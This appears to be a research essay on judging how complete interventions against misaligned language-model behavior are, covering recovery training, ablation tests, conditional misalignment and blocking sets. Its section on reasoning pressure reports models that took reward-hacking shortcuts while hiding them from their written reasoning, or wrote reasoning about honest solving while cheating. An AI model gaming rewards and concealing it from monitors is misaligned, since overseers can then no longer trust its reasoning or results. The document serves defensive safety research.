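Qi and colleagues found that standard safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer, and He and colleagues build on that work. A model trained this way rarely starts a bad answer but may continue one that has already begun. In terms of sufficient causes, a bad opening is one component, and the training removes it but leaves the others in place. If later training makes bad openings more common again, the rest of the old behavior can follow.

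Ordinary GRPO does little about this because it trains on answers the model writes from the beginning. Once bad openings are rare, the model almost never practices what to do after one.

PEARL supplies that practice. The researchers first collect bad answers from the misaligned model and cut each one off at a random point. The model in training then writes several continuations from that point, and also writes answers from the beginning. In the cheating task, a continuation earns +1 if it ends with the right option and −1 if it ends with the planted one. The method compares each continuation only with others that start from the same point, so that starts where the model already does well don't dominate the training. The model learns only from the words it wrote itself.

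The durability appears to come from the recovery practice. With groups of eight answers and two partial bad answers per prompt, misalignment stayed at or below 0.3% through all 18,000 additional examples of insecure code. With the same group size but no partial bad answers, it reached 3.22% after 2,000 examples. PEARL also generates more answers per prompt, which could have helped by itself, so He and colleagues gave GRPO the same total of 24 answers per prompt. PEARL still did better, especially after more harmful training.

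This difference may not show up in a test run straight after suppression. When the researchers skipped the short round of supervised fine-tuning that otherwise came before the test, 0.25% of answers were misaligned with GRPO and 0.13% with PEARL. Each test had 800 answers, so that is about two misaligned answers for GRPO and one for PEARL.

Starting from partial bad answers is not enough, however. Another method in the comparison also cut bad answers short, but then trained the model to imitate a fixed correction followed by sound reasoning. GPT-OSS-20B trained this way had a cheating rate of 35.4% after 2,000 more examples of cheating, almost the same as with ordinary supervised fine-tuning. PEARL's benefit may therefore depend on rewarding the model for corrections it generates itself. He and colleagues measured only behavior, so PEARL may leave the original mechanism intact and strengthen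 another one that interrupts it.

### Pressure on written reasoning

BLOCK-EM penalizes features that can change the behavior when researchers steer them. Training can also act on something that merely accompanies the behavior. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives figures on shortcuts, meaning cases of reward hacking, for a training run that put direct pressure on a model's written reasoning, the text it produces before its answer. Cheng (2026) quotes the passage in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

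The run was small and did not contribute to any production model. During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent, but features of the solutions that suggest shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

The 61% fall is in the use of certain words, but the number of openly discussed shortcuts probably fell by much less. Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start, 11 silently and 89 openly, and the total then rose by 26%. Of the 126 shortcuts at the end, about 46 would be silent and 80 open. Open shortcuts would have fallen by only 10%, while silent ones would have quadrupled. Someone who counted the words would think the training had removed 61% of the behavior, when the fraction removed would be −26%.

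The pressure acted on a sign of the behavior, not on a cause of it. Whatever leads a model to take a shortcut can also lead it to write about the shortcut, and training can suppress the writing without stopping the shortcut, just as washing the tobacco stains off a smoker's fingers doesn't prevent lung cancer. When Google hid the reasoning from the grading in a comparable run, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. This is good evidence that the pressure on the reasoning, and not some other effect of training, had suppressed the mentions.

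Written reasoning can also be a cause, because everything a model writes later depends on it. A model may need to work out a complicated shortcut in writing before taking it, in which case preventing it from writing down the plan would prevent the shortcut. In Google's run, the model may have stopped needing to write about its shortcuts, or it may have planned them in words that the count did not include. The published figures are consistent with either explanation.

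A penalty with a different purpose can also make reasoning misleading. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports that when open models were penalized for drifting from the original model's outputs, they still learned to cheat but wrote reasoning about genuinely solving the problem. A likely reason is that the original model would have written similar reasoning, so the penalty didn't discourage it, while cheating still earned a reward.

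## Does evidence of necessity overstate how complete a defense is?

Even without further training, an intervention may remove less of a model's harmful behavior in use than it did in testing, because users write different prompts. Evidence that a component is necessary makes this easy to overlook, since people may expect that if removing the component stopped the behavior in nearly every test run, it will do the same in use. Even accurate test measurements don't guarantee this.

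### The argument in five steps

1. Researchers call a component necessary because removing it ended the behavior on a set of test cases.
2. This shows only that no other sufficient cause was complete in those cases once the component was gone.
3. Researchers often elicit their test cases in one way, which favors one mechanism.
4. In use, inputs vary more, so other mechanisms are complete in a larger share of the harmful runs.
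5. The intervention therefore removes a smaller fraction of the harmful runs in use than in the test.

Joshi and colleagues come close to the second step when they write that an ablation supports claims about its effect over a particular set of prompts. Their review lists generalizing from one such set as a common pattern. The rest of the argument follows from the theory of sufficient causes, and no published study seems to make it in this form.

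Suppose a researcher collects 100 harmful runs from the model in the 1,000-run example, using prompts that mostly complete mechanism A:

| | A only | B only | Both | Removed by blocking A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test cases | 90 | 5 | 5 | 90% |
| 1,000-run example | 90 | 50 | 60 | 45% |

The model is the same in both rows, and so is the intervention. Only the mix of cases differs. With two mechanisms that don't affect each other,

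fraction removed by blocking A = 1 − share of harmful runs in which B is complete.

B is complete in 10% of the harmful test runs and 55% of the harmful runs in the example. The formula also shows that the fourth step requires a change in the proportions in which the mechanisms are completed. If users' prompts complete both mechanisms more often but in the same proportions, there are more harmful runs, but blocking A still removes 90% of them.

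Tests can also understate how complete a defense is. Red teams, people who deliberately try to make a model misbehave, may put several triggers in one prompt and so complete both mechanisms at once. If their 100 harmful runs include 20 with A only, 20 with B only and 60 with both, blocking A prevents only 20% of them, which would make the defense look worse than it is in the 1,000-run example.

The main reason to expect overstatement is that researchers choose what to block by finding the component that matters most on their own prompts. If those prompts favor A, they find A and test it on prompts that also favor A, so blocking it looks nearly complete. Blocking B would have looked nearly complete if the prompts had favored B. Holding out some prompts for the final test doesn't help much if they all come from the same source. Haseeb and Tahir, for example, took their nine test prompts from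 the same 69-prompt benchmark as the 50 they used to find the heads.

### Causes that drop off the list

A defense can also look complete because the list of causes is too short. Suppose a model has 100 harmful runs. Mechanism A alone produces 60 of them. In the other 40, mechanisms C and D are both fully in place, and either is enough to produce the harm. Removing A prevents 60 harmful runs, but removing only C or only D prevents none. If researchers list only the mechanisms whose individual removal prevents harm, they will list only A, and a defense that blocks every cause on the list will still leave 40 harmful runs.

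A researcher who tests one mechanism at a time will list only A as a cause. A defense that blocks A then covers every listed cause and 100% of the measured importance, but 40% of the harmful runs remain. Mueller warns that searches miss redundant causes in this way but does not apply the point to defenses.

Anyone who runs the defended model on those cases will notice the remaining 40 harmful runs. The mistake is more likely to last if the test prompts rarely complete C and D, because few harmful runs then remain to notice. It can also last if the behavior is so rare that developers rely on the list instead of a measured rate.

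### Do different prompts use different mechanisms?

Much of the evidence on this question comes from simple language tasks. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) took 1,000 prompts for a task, written from several sentence templates, and identified a circuit for each prompt separately. For subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the templates fell into two groups, with circuits that overlapped substantially within each group and hardly at all between the groups.

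Wu and colleagues conclude that a single circuit for a whole task may be impossible to find, because a task has no fixed number of templates. They also argue that researchers can't reliably predict what an intervention will do on a template they haven't tried. In one case, they tried to make plural verbs more likely on one prompt by using a circuit from another, but singular verbs became more likely instead.

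*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) likewise reports that circuits for the drink task form distinct families. Some attention heads do the same thing whichever name comes first, while others stay in the circuit but work differently. Replacing a head's whole output could therefore still work on a new template where removing a single direction from that output does not.

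But different circuits can implement the same mechanism. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* studies a task in which a model repeats a sequence of tokens it has already seen. The researchers varied only how common the tokens were in the training data, and extracted 75 circuits from five models. The circuits differed, and those for rare tokens were larger. However, connections found only with rare tokens also helped with common ones, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, the connections that most circuits shared were enough to achieve at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

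To check that their tests could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small models to copy from the prompt after one cue and answer from memory after another. In six of these models, direct ablations confirmed that copying and answering from memory used different components, and the tests detected the difference.

This weakens the evidence from Wu and colleagues, which mostly concerns overlap. Random variation in the search can't be the whole explanation, because circuits within each group of templates did overlap. But if several connections are interchangeable, a small difference between templates could consistently lead the search to select some of them over others. However, rewriting a sentence is a larger change than using rarer words, so it may well involve a different mechanism.

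A better test is to find a circuit on one kind of prompt and try it on another. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) does this and accounts for differences caused by random sampling of test prompts. It treats each direction separately, since a circuit found on one variant of a task may work on a second variant even if the second variant's circuit doesn't work on the first.

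*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* reports such a one-way result. Copying the circuit's activations from other templates into the simplest one worked well, but copying them from the simplest one into the others did not. The circuit was otherwise fairly general. Except when an adverb was added before the verb, its sufficiency score on most altered versions of the main template was 81% to 88%, compared with 83% on the original. But a defender needs to know that nothing else could do the same job on the new prompts, and these activation tests don't show that.

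Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, ran removal tests on six tasks in five models. For each example, they selected the 10% of attention heads and MLPs that mattered most as its circuit. Under one scoring method, typically 88.6% of an example's circuit consisted of components that appeared in the circuits of at least half of the task's examples. On most tasks, removing these shared components lowered accuracy on new examples more than removing random ones did.

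That is less reassuring for a defense than it sounds, because removing another task's circuit lowered accuracy almost as much as removing the task's own. The difference was 0.7 percentage points with one scoring method and 5.4 with the other. Large components recur across prompts partly because the model uses them for many things.

Single neurons were more specific to a task but recurred much less. Shared neurons made up only 3.9% of a typical example's circuit, but removing them considerably hurt performance on most tasks. A defense aimed at small components can therefore work on new prompts even if most of the neurons involved differ between prompts.

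### Shared directions and heads in misaligned models

Some early evidence suggested that emergent misalignment has one common cause. According to Li and colleagues, Soligo and colleagues reported in 2025 that models trained on different harmful datasets had very similar misalignment directions, with cosine similarities mostly above 0.8. If the same direction caused misalignment in every model and on every prompt, removing it would work everywhere, so testing on narrow prompts would do little harm.

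Li and colleagues found similar directions only when the training data had a similar format:

| Model | Training data compared | Average cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo | Medical advice and financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Olmo | Financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and odd aesthetic preferences | 0.80 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and the same advice rewritten as code | 0.46 |
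| Qwen | Medical advice and aesthetic preferences rewritten as code | −0.12 |

Comparing medical advice with its rewritten version is especially informative because the harmful content stays the same and only the format changes. Across the models and datasets tested, rewriting advice as code or code as advice lowered the rate of misalignment after training by an average of 52.5%.

The table fits the earlier ablation result, in which removing the insecure-code model's direction from the medical model made misaligned answers more common. A developer who had tested this removal only on the insecure-code model could have made the medical model worse by applying it there.

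However, these are differences between models, and the five-step argument depends on one model having several mechanisms. Li and colleagues trained each model on a single dataset. A model trained on both bad advice and insecure code might learn both directions, with advice questions activating one and coding questions the other, or it might learn a single direction for both. Two unrelated directions could also act through the same later components, so that blocking those components would stop the effects of both.

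Haseeb and Tahir found three attention heads that appeared in the top-five lists of all three of their models. If the lists were random, the chance of even one such head would be below one in a thousand. But random lists are an easy baseline to beat, since some heads may matter after almost any training, as Li and Subramani's results suggest.

The transplant experiment is more persuasive. Haseeb and Tahir copied the output of the three shared heads from one misaligned model into another and measured the second model's preference for fixed misaligned answers over aligned ones. The copied output had 59% to 119% of the effect of the model's own heads, so the three models seem to use these heads in much the same way.

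But all three models had learned from bad advice, and Li and colleagues also find similar directions in models trained that way. The search also favored heads that push activations along each model's average misalignment direction, so it could have missed a mechanism that works along a different direction. And a shared mechanism doesn't have to be complete. In the medical model, replacing the five chosen heads still left 22.9% of answers misaligned, compared with 33.5% after random replacements.

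### Misalignment that appears only with a cue

Other mechanisms may matter more in use than in testing, depending partly on how varied the test prompts are. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) separated a prompt's topic from its task by combining three topics (medicine, finance and sports) with four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarization). They trained models on bad answers from one combination and tested them on all twelve.

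Misalignment spread more to prompts with the same task than to prompts with the same topic. A test that asks for advice on thirty topics may therefore miss much of the variation that matters, even though it looks varied. Prompts also differ in how easily a model can answer them harmfully. For example, a model can give a plausible but harmful answer much more easily to an open question about a risky investment than to a request to summarize a passage of mathematics.

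Askin and colleagues also found evidence that a defense can generalize widely. When they retrained the misaligned models on good answers from a single combination, misalignment on 240 varied prompts usually fell to nearly zero, whichever task had caused it. This would make sense if the tasks shared a cause that the retraining removed.

However, a rate near zero on ordinary prompts can be misleading. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested several training methods meant to prevent or undo emergent misalignment. They asked the models standard questions, then repeated them with cues that resembled the harmful training data, such as an instruction to format the answer as a Python string.

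| Training | Misaligned, standard questions | Misaligned, with a cue |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, recipes of which 20% were poisonous fish dishes | 0% | 1.4% to 8.7% on three selected questions |
| GPT-4o, good chat answers mixed with 20% insecure code | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o, insecure code followed by 10,000 good chat answers | near 0% | 0.41% |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code that users request for teaching | near 0% | 7.1% |

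Mixing in good answers helped much less than results on the standard questions suggested. With the coding cue, cutting the share of insecure code in the mix from 90% to 20% lowered the rate of misaligned answers only from 25.0% to 22.3%, a reduction of about a tenth. Training on good answers afterward worked far better, and in that case the standard questions missed only a small remaining problem.

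The experiments measured only behavior, so they don't show that the cues activate a second mechanism. There may be only one mechanism, with the cue supplying a part it needs. Training on mixed data may teach a model to use that mechanism only when the prompt resembles the harmful examples. A standard test would then exaggerate the defense's effect even without a second mechanism. The conclusion of the five-step argument can therefore be true even if its fourth step is false.

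If the cue completes the only mechanism, blocking that mechanism should work with or without the cue, as long as developers look for the mechanism on prompts where it is active. If the cue activates a second mechanism, developers have to block both.

It is also unclear how common such cues are in ordinary use. Dubiński and colleagues chose their cues because they resembled the training data. Requests for output in a code format are presumably common among programmers and rare among most other users, so the same defense could work well in one product and badly in another.

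### Removal tests can also understate a cause

One might object that redundancy makes removal tests understate a cause's role. In the 1,000-run example, blocking A removes 45% of the harmful runs, although A may have helped to produce as many as 75%. Evidence of necessity would then seem to understate A's role, not exaggerate it as critics say.

Although the objection is right that 45% is only a minimum for A's involvement on those inputs, that figure correctly measures how much harm blocking A prevents, which is what the defender wants to know.

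It is a problem when a removal test understates a cause that researchers then leave out of a defense. In the test with 90 A-only runs, blocking B prevents only 5 of the 100 harmful runs, so B would rank near the bottom of any list of causes. But on the inputs of the 1,000-run example, B produces all 110 of the harmful runs that remain once A is blocked. Because the removal test understated B, a defense without B looked nearly complete.

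A's score could also be lower on other inputs. If B were complete in every harmful run during actual use, blocking A would remove none of the harmful behavior.

### When effects add up

Mueller concedes that components that promote the same output usually act like ADDERs, so removal tests can detect each one. Chen and colleagues found some support for this in GPT-2 small, where ADDERs contributed significantly more to the output than ANDs or ORs did. If this holds for harmful behavior in larger models, removal tests should miss few causes entirely.

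This reply answers much of the worry about causes that drop off the list, but not all of it. Chen and colleagues found very different numbers of ANDs, ORs and ADDERs depending on the search method. One method found roughly equal numbers of each, and another found far more ADDERs. An effect that is measurable in principle can also be too small to detect in practice. If removing a component lowered the misalignment rate of Haseeb and Tahir's finance model by a twentieth, from 50.7% to about 48%, the change would be smaller than the standard error for 144 answers, which is at least 4 percentage points.

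Even when the mechanisms' effects are additive, a defense that works on the test prompts can also fail when the mix of inputs changes. Suppose an answer is harmful when the total push toward harm exceeds 1 unit. On the test prompts, A contributes 0.8 and B contributes 0.4, for a total of 1.2. Removing A leaves 0.4, so the answer becomes harmless and A looks necessary. On prompts that activate both mechanisms three times as strongly, A contributes 2.4 and B contributes 1.2, so the answer is still harmful after A is removed. A test on the milder prompts could have measured B's effect, but it would not have shown that B could be enough by itself.

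### Measuring the outcome directly

The strongest reply to this argument is that developers can put the defense in place and count the harmful runs, without knowing how many mechanisms the model has or whether any component is necessary. Joshi and colleagues attribute a similar view to Nanda and colleagues, that researchers should judge their methods by results on well-chosen practical tasks.

This reply is correct for a fixed model and a known mix of inputs. If developers test enough runs, sampled at random from the target distribution, and judge them reliably, they can directly estimate the fraction of harmful runs the defense removes. Evidence of necessity then adds nothing to the estimate. If the defended model has 45% fewer harmful runs on such a sample, the defense removes about 45%, even if an earlier ablation removed 90% on other prompts.

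Developers can rarely sample the target distribution so well, partly because dangerous contexts can be rare. Suppose one prompt in 200 contains a cue that leads to misaligned answers 22.3% of the time, and other prompts never lead to them. The overall rate is then about 0.11%, and a random test of 1,000 prompts has a 33% chance of finding no misaligned answers. Someone who knows what activates the mechanism can deliberately test prompts that contain the cue.

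Developers can also misread an accurately measured outcome. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, trained a Qwen model on risky financial advice and then on good advice. Misalignment fell sharply after only 40 good examples and stayed low through another round of risky advice. But the good answers were much longer than the risky ones, and after Rao and colleagues matched the lengths, they could make the repaired model misaligned again. They could not have learned from counting misaligned answers that the repair's apparent durability depended on the length of the training examples.

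Finally, an outcome measured on one mix of inputs doesn't say how well the defense will work on another. Developers can partly solve this by measuring the fraction removed separately for each type of prompt and then combining the results:

fraction removed in use = sum over prompt types of (that type's share of harmful runs without the defense × fraction removed for that type).

Suppose a defense removes 90% of harmful runs on advice prompts and 20% on coding prompts. Coding prompts make up 10% of use, but without the defense they lead to harm five times as often as advice prompts, so they account for 36% of the harmful runs. Overall, the defense removes 0.64 × 90% + 0.36 × 20%, or about 65%, of harmful runs. Weighting by the number of prompts instead would give 83%, which is too high.

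This calculation assumes that the fraction for each type is the same in use as in the test. It would be wrong if the coding prompts in the test completed A more often than users' coding prompts do, and it can't cover a type of prompt that nobody tested. Joshi and colleagues connect such problems with transportability, the theory of when a causal effect measured in one population also holds in another. They ask whether its criteria could predict, before anyone edits a model, which prompts the edit will work on. Knowing the mechanisms could help with such predictions. If researchers learn from a model's activations that a new type of prompt completes B without A, they can predict that blocking A won't help on those prompts before seeing a harmful answer to one.

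## Finding a set of interventions that blocks every cause

Suppose a harmful behavior has three sufficient causes, {A, B}, {A, C} and {D, E}, where each letter is a component of the model. Disabling A blocks the first two, but the model still misbehaves whenever D and E are both active. To prevent the behavior altogether, a developer has to disable a blocking set, which contains at least one component from every sufficient cause.

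The developer can break {A, B} and {A, C} by disabling either A alone or both B and C, and can break {D, E} by disabling either D or E. This gives four blocking sets with no unnecessary members: {A, D}, {A, E}, {B, C, D} and {B, C, E}. The last two are larger, but if the developer disabled only C and D, for example, A and B together could still produce the behavior.

### The same problem in engineering

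Engineers have worked on this problem since the 1960s. Ruijters and Stoelinga, in *Fault Tree Analysis*, describe diagrams that show how failures of single parts combine to make a system fail. In their example, a computer fails if its bus fails or if both of its processing units fail. Each unit has its own processor, but they share a power supply and three memory modules, any one of which can fail without stopping either unit.

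A minimal cut set is a combination of failures that is just enough to bring the system down, such as two memory modules failing while the computer is in use. A minimal path set is a set of parts, all of them necessary, that keeps the system running as long as none of them fails. One example is the bus, the power supply, one processor and two memory modules.

If we treat harmful behavior as the system failure, the minimal cut sets are the sufficient causes and the minimal path sets are the blocking sets. Biologists, however, use "cut set" for the blocking set. In *Enumeration of Smallest Intervention Strategies in Genome-Scale Metabolic Networks*, a cut set is a group of chemical reactions to knock out that includes at least one from every pathway leading to an unwanted result.

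The computer example also has a blocking set with only one member. In the diagram, a failure counts only while the computer is in use, so "the computer is in use" is part of every cut set. Leaving the computer switched off therefore prevents every failure, but it also means nobody can use the computer.

For a language model, the difficult part of finding the smallest blocking set is listing all the sufficient causes. Given that list, finding the set is a standard problem called minimum hitting set. The problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every large case quickly, but *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) notes that modern software can often solve it in practice.

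*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* also proves that, if you know every circuit that can do a job, you can find a smallest blocking set by choosing the fewest components that include at least one from each circuit. The proof assumes that adding components to a working circuit never stops it from working. The paper gives a small example where this assumption fails. Removing any one of three components breaks the circuit, but removing a particular two of them together does not. Language models can behave this way too, since removing some components can make a behavior more common. Developers therefore have to test a blocking set as a whole, even if each component passed a test alone.

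### One shared component or several separate blocks

No component belongs to all three causes in the example. If all three needed a component F, then F would be a necessary cause, and disabling it would block all three. It would also block any undiscovered mechanism that needs F, whereas separate blocks stop only the mechanisms that someone has found. But the defense would depend on a single block, and a mechanism that developed without F in later training would not be blocked.

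A shared component can also act earlier than the mechanisms, by activating all of them. Reliability engineers worry about similar common causes, such as a part and its spare having the same defect because they came from the same manufacturer. Ruijters and Stoelinga point out that engineers can't find such a link from the fault tree alone, so they rely on experts to suspect it. Likewise, a list of mechanisms may not show that one early component activates them all.

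### Evidence for shared components

Some circuits come close to being blocking sets. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, the four larger models got at least 92.9% of the copying items right with nothing removed. Across all five models, removing a circuit reduced accuracy to zero for 69 of the 75 circuits. For each of the other six, removing it left at most one right answer in 225.

These sets are large, however, averaging 2.8% of the connections in the largest model and 30.9% in the smallest. Because a circuit has to include everything the task needs, much of it is probably unnecessary for blocking the task. An accuracy of zero also doesn't show that the rest of the model still worked.

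Cutting only some of a component's connections can leave others that still produce the behavior. The researchers ran each model with only the connections that appeared in the circuits for all five kinds of input, and accuracy was between 12% and 62%. When they also kept every other outgoing connection of the same components, accuracy rose to between 51% and 99%. The unselected connections can therefore contribute much of a model's accuracy, so a defender who cuts only the selected ones may block less of the behavior than expected.

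*Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* found a much smaller set. The models it tested had to continue sentences such as "The bridge was inspected by the", which suggests a person, and "The bridge was flooded by the", which suggests a thing. The researchers scored each altered model from 1 (it responded as usual) to 0 (it responded as though it had read the other verb). Removing the 20 highest-ranked connections lowered the score to between 0.01 and 0.06 in all four models. No other set of 20 that they tried lowered it below 0.58. Circuits that could do most of the task alone needed between 1,342 and 16,806 connections, so a blocking set can be far smaller than a circuit.

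But the researchers removed a connection by giving it the value from the other sentence, and one of the highest-ranked connections carries the input text into the first MLP. Replacing its value is close to giving the model the other sentence's verb. So it is not surprising that no later mechanism makes up for the loss, just as no mechanism for agreeing with a user's opinion could act if the opinion were deleted from the prompt. The connection is a real bottleneck, but we learn little from it about whether the later mechanisms share anything.

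The circuits also did poorly on a variant with different sentences and with names as the answers. The full models got 84% to 94% of these items right, but the circuits got 5% to 52%. Parts of the models outside the circuits must contribute to these answers, so removing the 20 connections may not be enough on such prompts.

A single neuron can be a blocking set for one question. In Yavuz's experiment with two-step questions, changing one neuron flipped the preferred answer on 8 of the 28 questions where changing the full group of 12 neurons did. But a group chosen for one question had much weaker effects on others, so a defender would need to find different neurons for different questions.

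In Li and Subramani's results on Boolean logic, however, the attention heads and MLPs that recurred across examples mattered little more than randomly chosen heads and MLPs. A component can therefore appear in nearly every run without being a good target for blocking.

Removing a task's own neurons lowered accuracy by 27 to 29 percentage points more than removing another task's neurons, except in the drink task, where removing its neurons didn't change accuracy. The gap was much larger than for heads and MLPs, so neurons were better targets in that respect. But few of the neurons recur from one example to the next, which makes it harder to know whether a chosen set covers every cause.

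### Shared components also do harmless work

In Llama-3.2-3B, Li and Subramani found 17 components that belonged to the circuits for all six tasks, from addition to science questions. Fourteen were MLPs and three were attention heads, one of which mostly attends to the start of the text whatever the task. Li and Subramani suggest that the MLPs do general work, such as storing knowledge and turning words into a form that later layers can use. They add that a network can represent more concepts than it has dimensions, so unrelated concepts have to share components.

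Several mechanisms that produce a harmful answer may share little except what the model needs for any answer, such as reading the question. A search for parts that they all share will therefore tend to find general-purpose ones.

Removing a task's components doesn't always damage other tasks as much. Some components belonged to the circuit for addition but not to another task's circuit, and removing them eliminated 95% of the model's accuracy on addition, compared with 25% on the other tasks. For each of the other five tasks, however, removing the components outside the shared core damaged other tasks about as much as the task itself, or more.

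Biologists had the same problem when they tried to redesign the metabolism of microbes. *In silico profiling of Escherichia coli and Saccharomyces cerevisiae as terpenoid factories* notes that the original definition of a cut set allowed desired functions to disappear along with the unwanted one. Researchers therefore required the desired function to remain possible. In an example from *Minimal cut sets in metabolic networks*, eight minimal cut sets block one product, but only four of them still allow the cell to make another.

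Developers can choose among blocking sets in a similar way. Suppose that disabling A costs the model 6 percentage points of accuracy on ordinary tasks, disabling E costs 2, and disabling B, C or D costs 1 each. If the losses add up, the four sets compare as follows:

| Blocking set | Components disabled | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|
| {A, D} | 2 | 7 points |
| {A, E} | 2 | 8 points |
| {B, C, D} | 3 | 3 points |
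| {B, C, E} | 3 | 4 points |

The best set here has three members because the model also uses A for many harmless tasks. If the model needed both A and B for such tasks, no acceptable set would block every cause, because {A, B} would always remain intact. The developer would then need a finer intervention, such as removing one direction from A's output instead of all of it. Li and Subramani say that their findings apply less directly to interventions on directions, so the side effects may be smaller.

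### Searching in rounds

Nobody has a complete list of sufficient causes for a language model's harmful behavior, so developers have to discover them as they go. They can do this in rounds:

1. Run the original model on a random sample of inputs from the target distribution and collect the harmful runs.
2. Find a mechanism that drives many of these runs, and disable whichever of its components the model can best do without.
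3. Run the altered model on new inputs and collect the harmful runs that remain.
4. Look for what drives those runs, with the earlier blocks still in place.
5. Disable a component of that mechanism too, and return to step 3.

The new inputs in step 3 should include ordinary inputs as well as ones that resemble earlier failures, because a block can cause new harm. The blocks must stay in place in step 4 because a backup may be inactive while the main mechanism works. Conditional co-ablation is one way to look for such backups.

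Suppose the original model has 100 harmful runs. Only {A, B} is complete in 40 of them, only {A, C} in 30, only {D, E} in 20, and both {A, B} and {D, E} in the other 10. For simplicity, the developers use the same inputs in every round. Disabling B leaves 60 harmful runs, disabling C as well leaves 30, and then disabling D leaves none. Disabling D first would have prevented only 20 harmful runs, because {A, B} would still have caused harm in the 10 runs where both sets were complete. With B already disabled, disabling D prevents those 10 as well, for a total of 30.

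A round can also be useful without preventing any harmful runs, if a second mechanism can cause the harm by itself in all of them. Developers should keep the block provisionally while they look for that mechanism. When the search is over, they can restore the disabled components one at a time to see which blocks they still need.

Researchers have carried out parts of this search. Wang and colleagues found the backup name movers in GPT-2 small in a second round. About half of the model's preference for the right name survived both removals, so there was more left to find in a third round. Ustaomeroglu and Qu also ran a second round after misalignment returned.

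*Trust a Few* (2026) connects blocking sets with Reiter's theory of diagnosis, in which a diagnosis must include at least one member of every set of conflicting assumptions. A theorem prover identifies the assumptions in each conflict. In a language model, each remaining harmful run similarly shows that the current blocking set is incomplete, but it provides only an answer, so researchers still have to work out which components produced it.

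### When to stop

A search based on sampled runs can't rule out further causes the way a theorem prover can sometimes rule out further conflicts. A cause may need a rare combination of conditions that never occurred in the sample. Ruijters and Stoelinga point out that even engineers with a complete fault tree can miss cut sets if they search by simulating random failures.

Testing every combination of components isn't feasible either, unless there are few of them. Yavuz could test every subset of 12 neurons, but the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small have about 2 × 10⁴³ subsets. Every search method can also miss causes. The second search in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, for example, could have missed a backup that appears only with different data or a different measure.

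Mathematical proofs can cover more than a sample of inputs, but so far only in small networks. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* tested image classifiers on tasks such as recognizing handwritten digits and traffic signs. When circuits were found using sampled inputs, only 9.5% to 46.5% of the circuits, depending on the task, stayed accurate for every small change to those inputs. When a method proved each step, all the circuits stayed accurate, but each took an average of 3 to 50 minutes to find instead of less than a second. The proofs cover only small changes to particular images, a much narrower range of inputs than the prompts a language model receives.

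Developers should therefore decide when to stop based on the rate of harmful runs in the defended model, measured on fresh inputs from the target distribution, rather than on whether they can find another mechanism. They should choose in advance the highest rate they can accept and continue until the upper confidence limit on the measured rate is below it. If they can accept one harmful run in 1,000, they need about 3,000 independent runs with no harmful answer.

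Repeated testing makes it easier to pass by luck. A model whose true rate is one in 1,000 has about a 5% chance of producing no harmful answers in 3,000 runs. If the developers test after each of five rounds, and no round improves the model, they have about a 23% chance of at least one clean result. They should therefore use the tests between rounds only to guide the search, and keep a separate set of inputs for a single final test. If the model fails that test, they can use its harmful runs in the next round, but they will need new inputs for the next final test.

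The search can continue only as long as the model keeps enough of its other abilities. If blocking another cause would weaken those abilities too much and the model's rate of harmful behavior is still too high, the developers have to find a narrower intervention, retrain the model or restrict its use.
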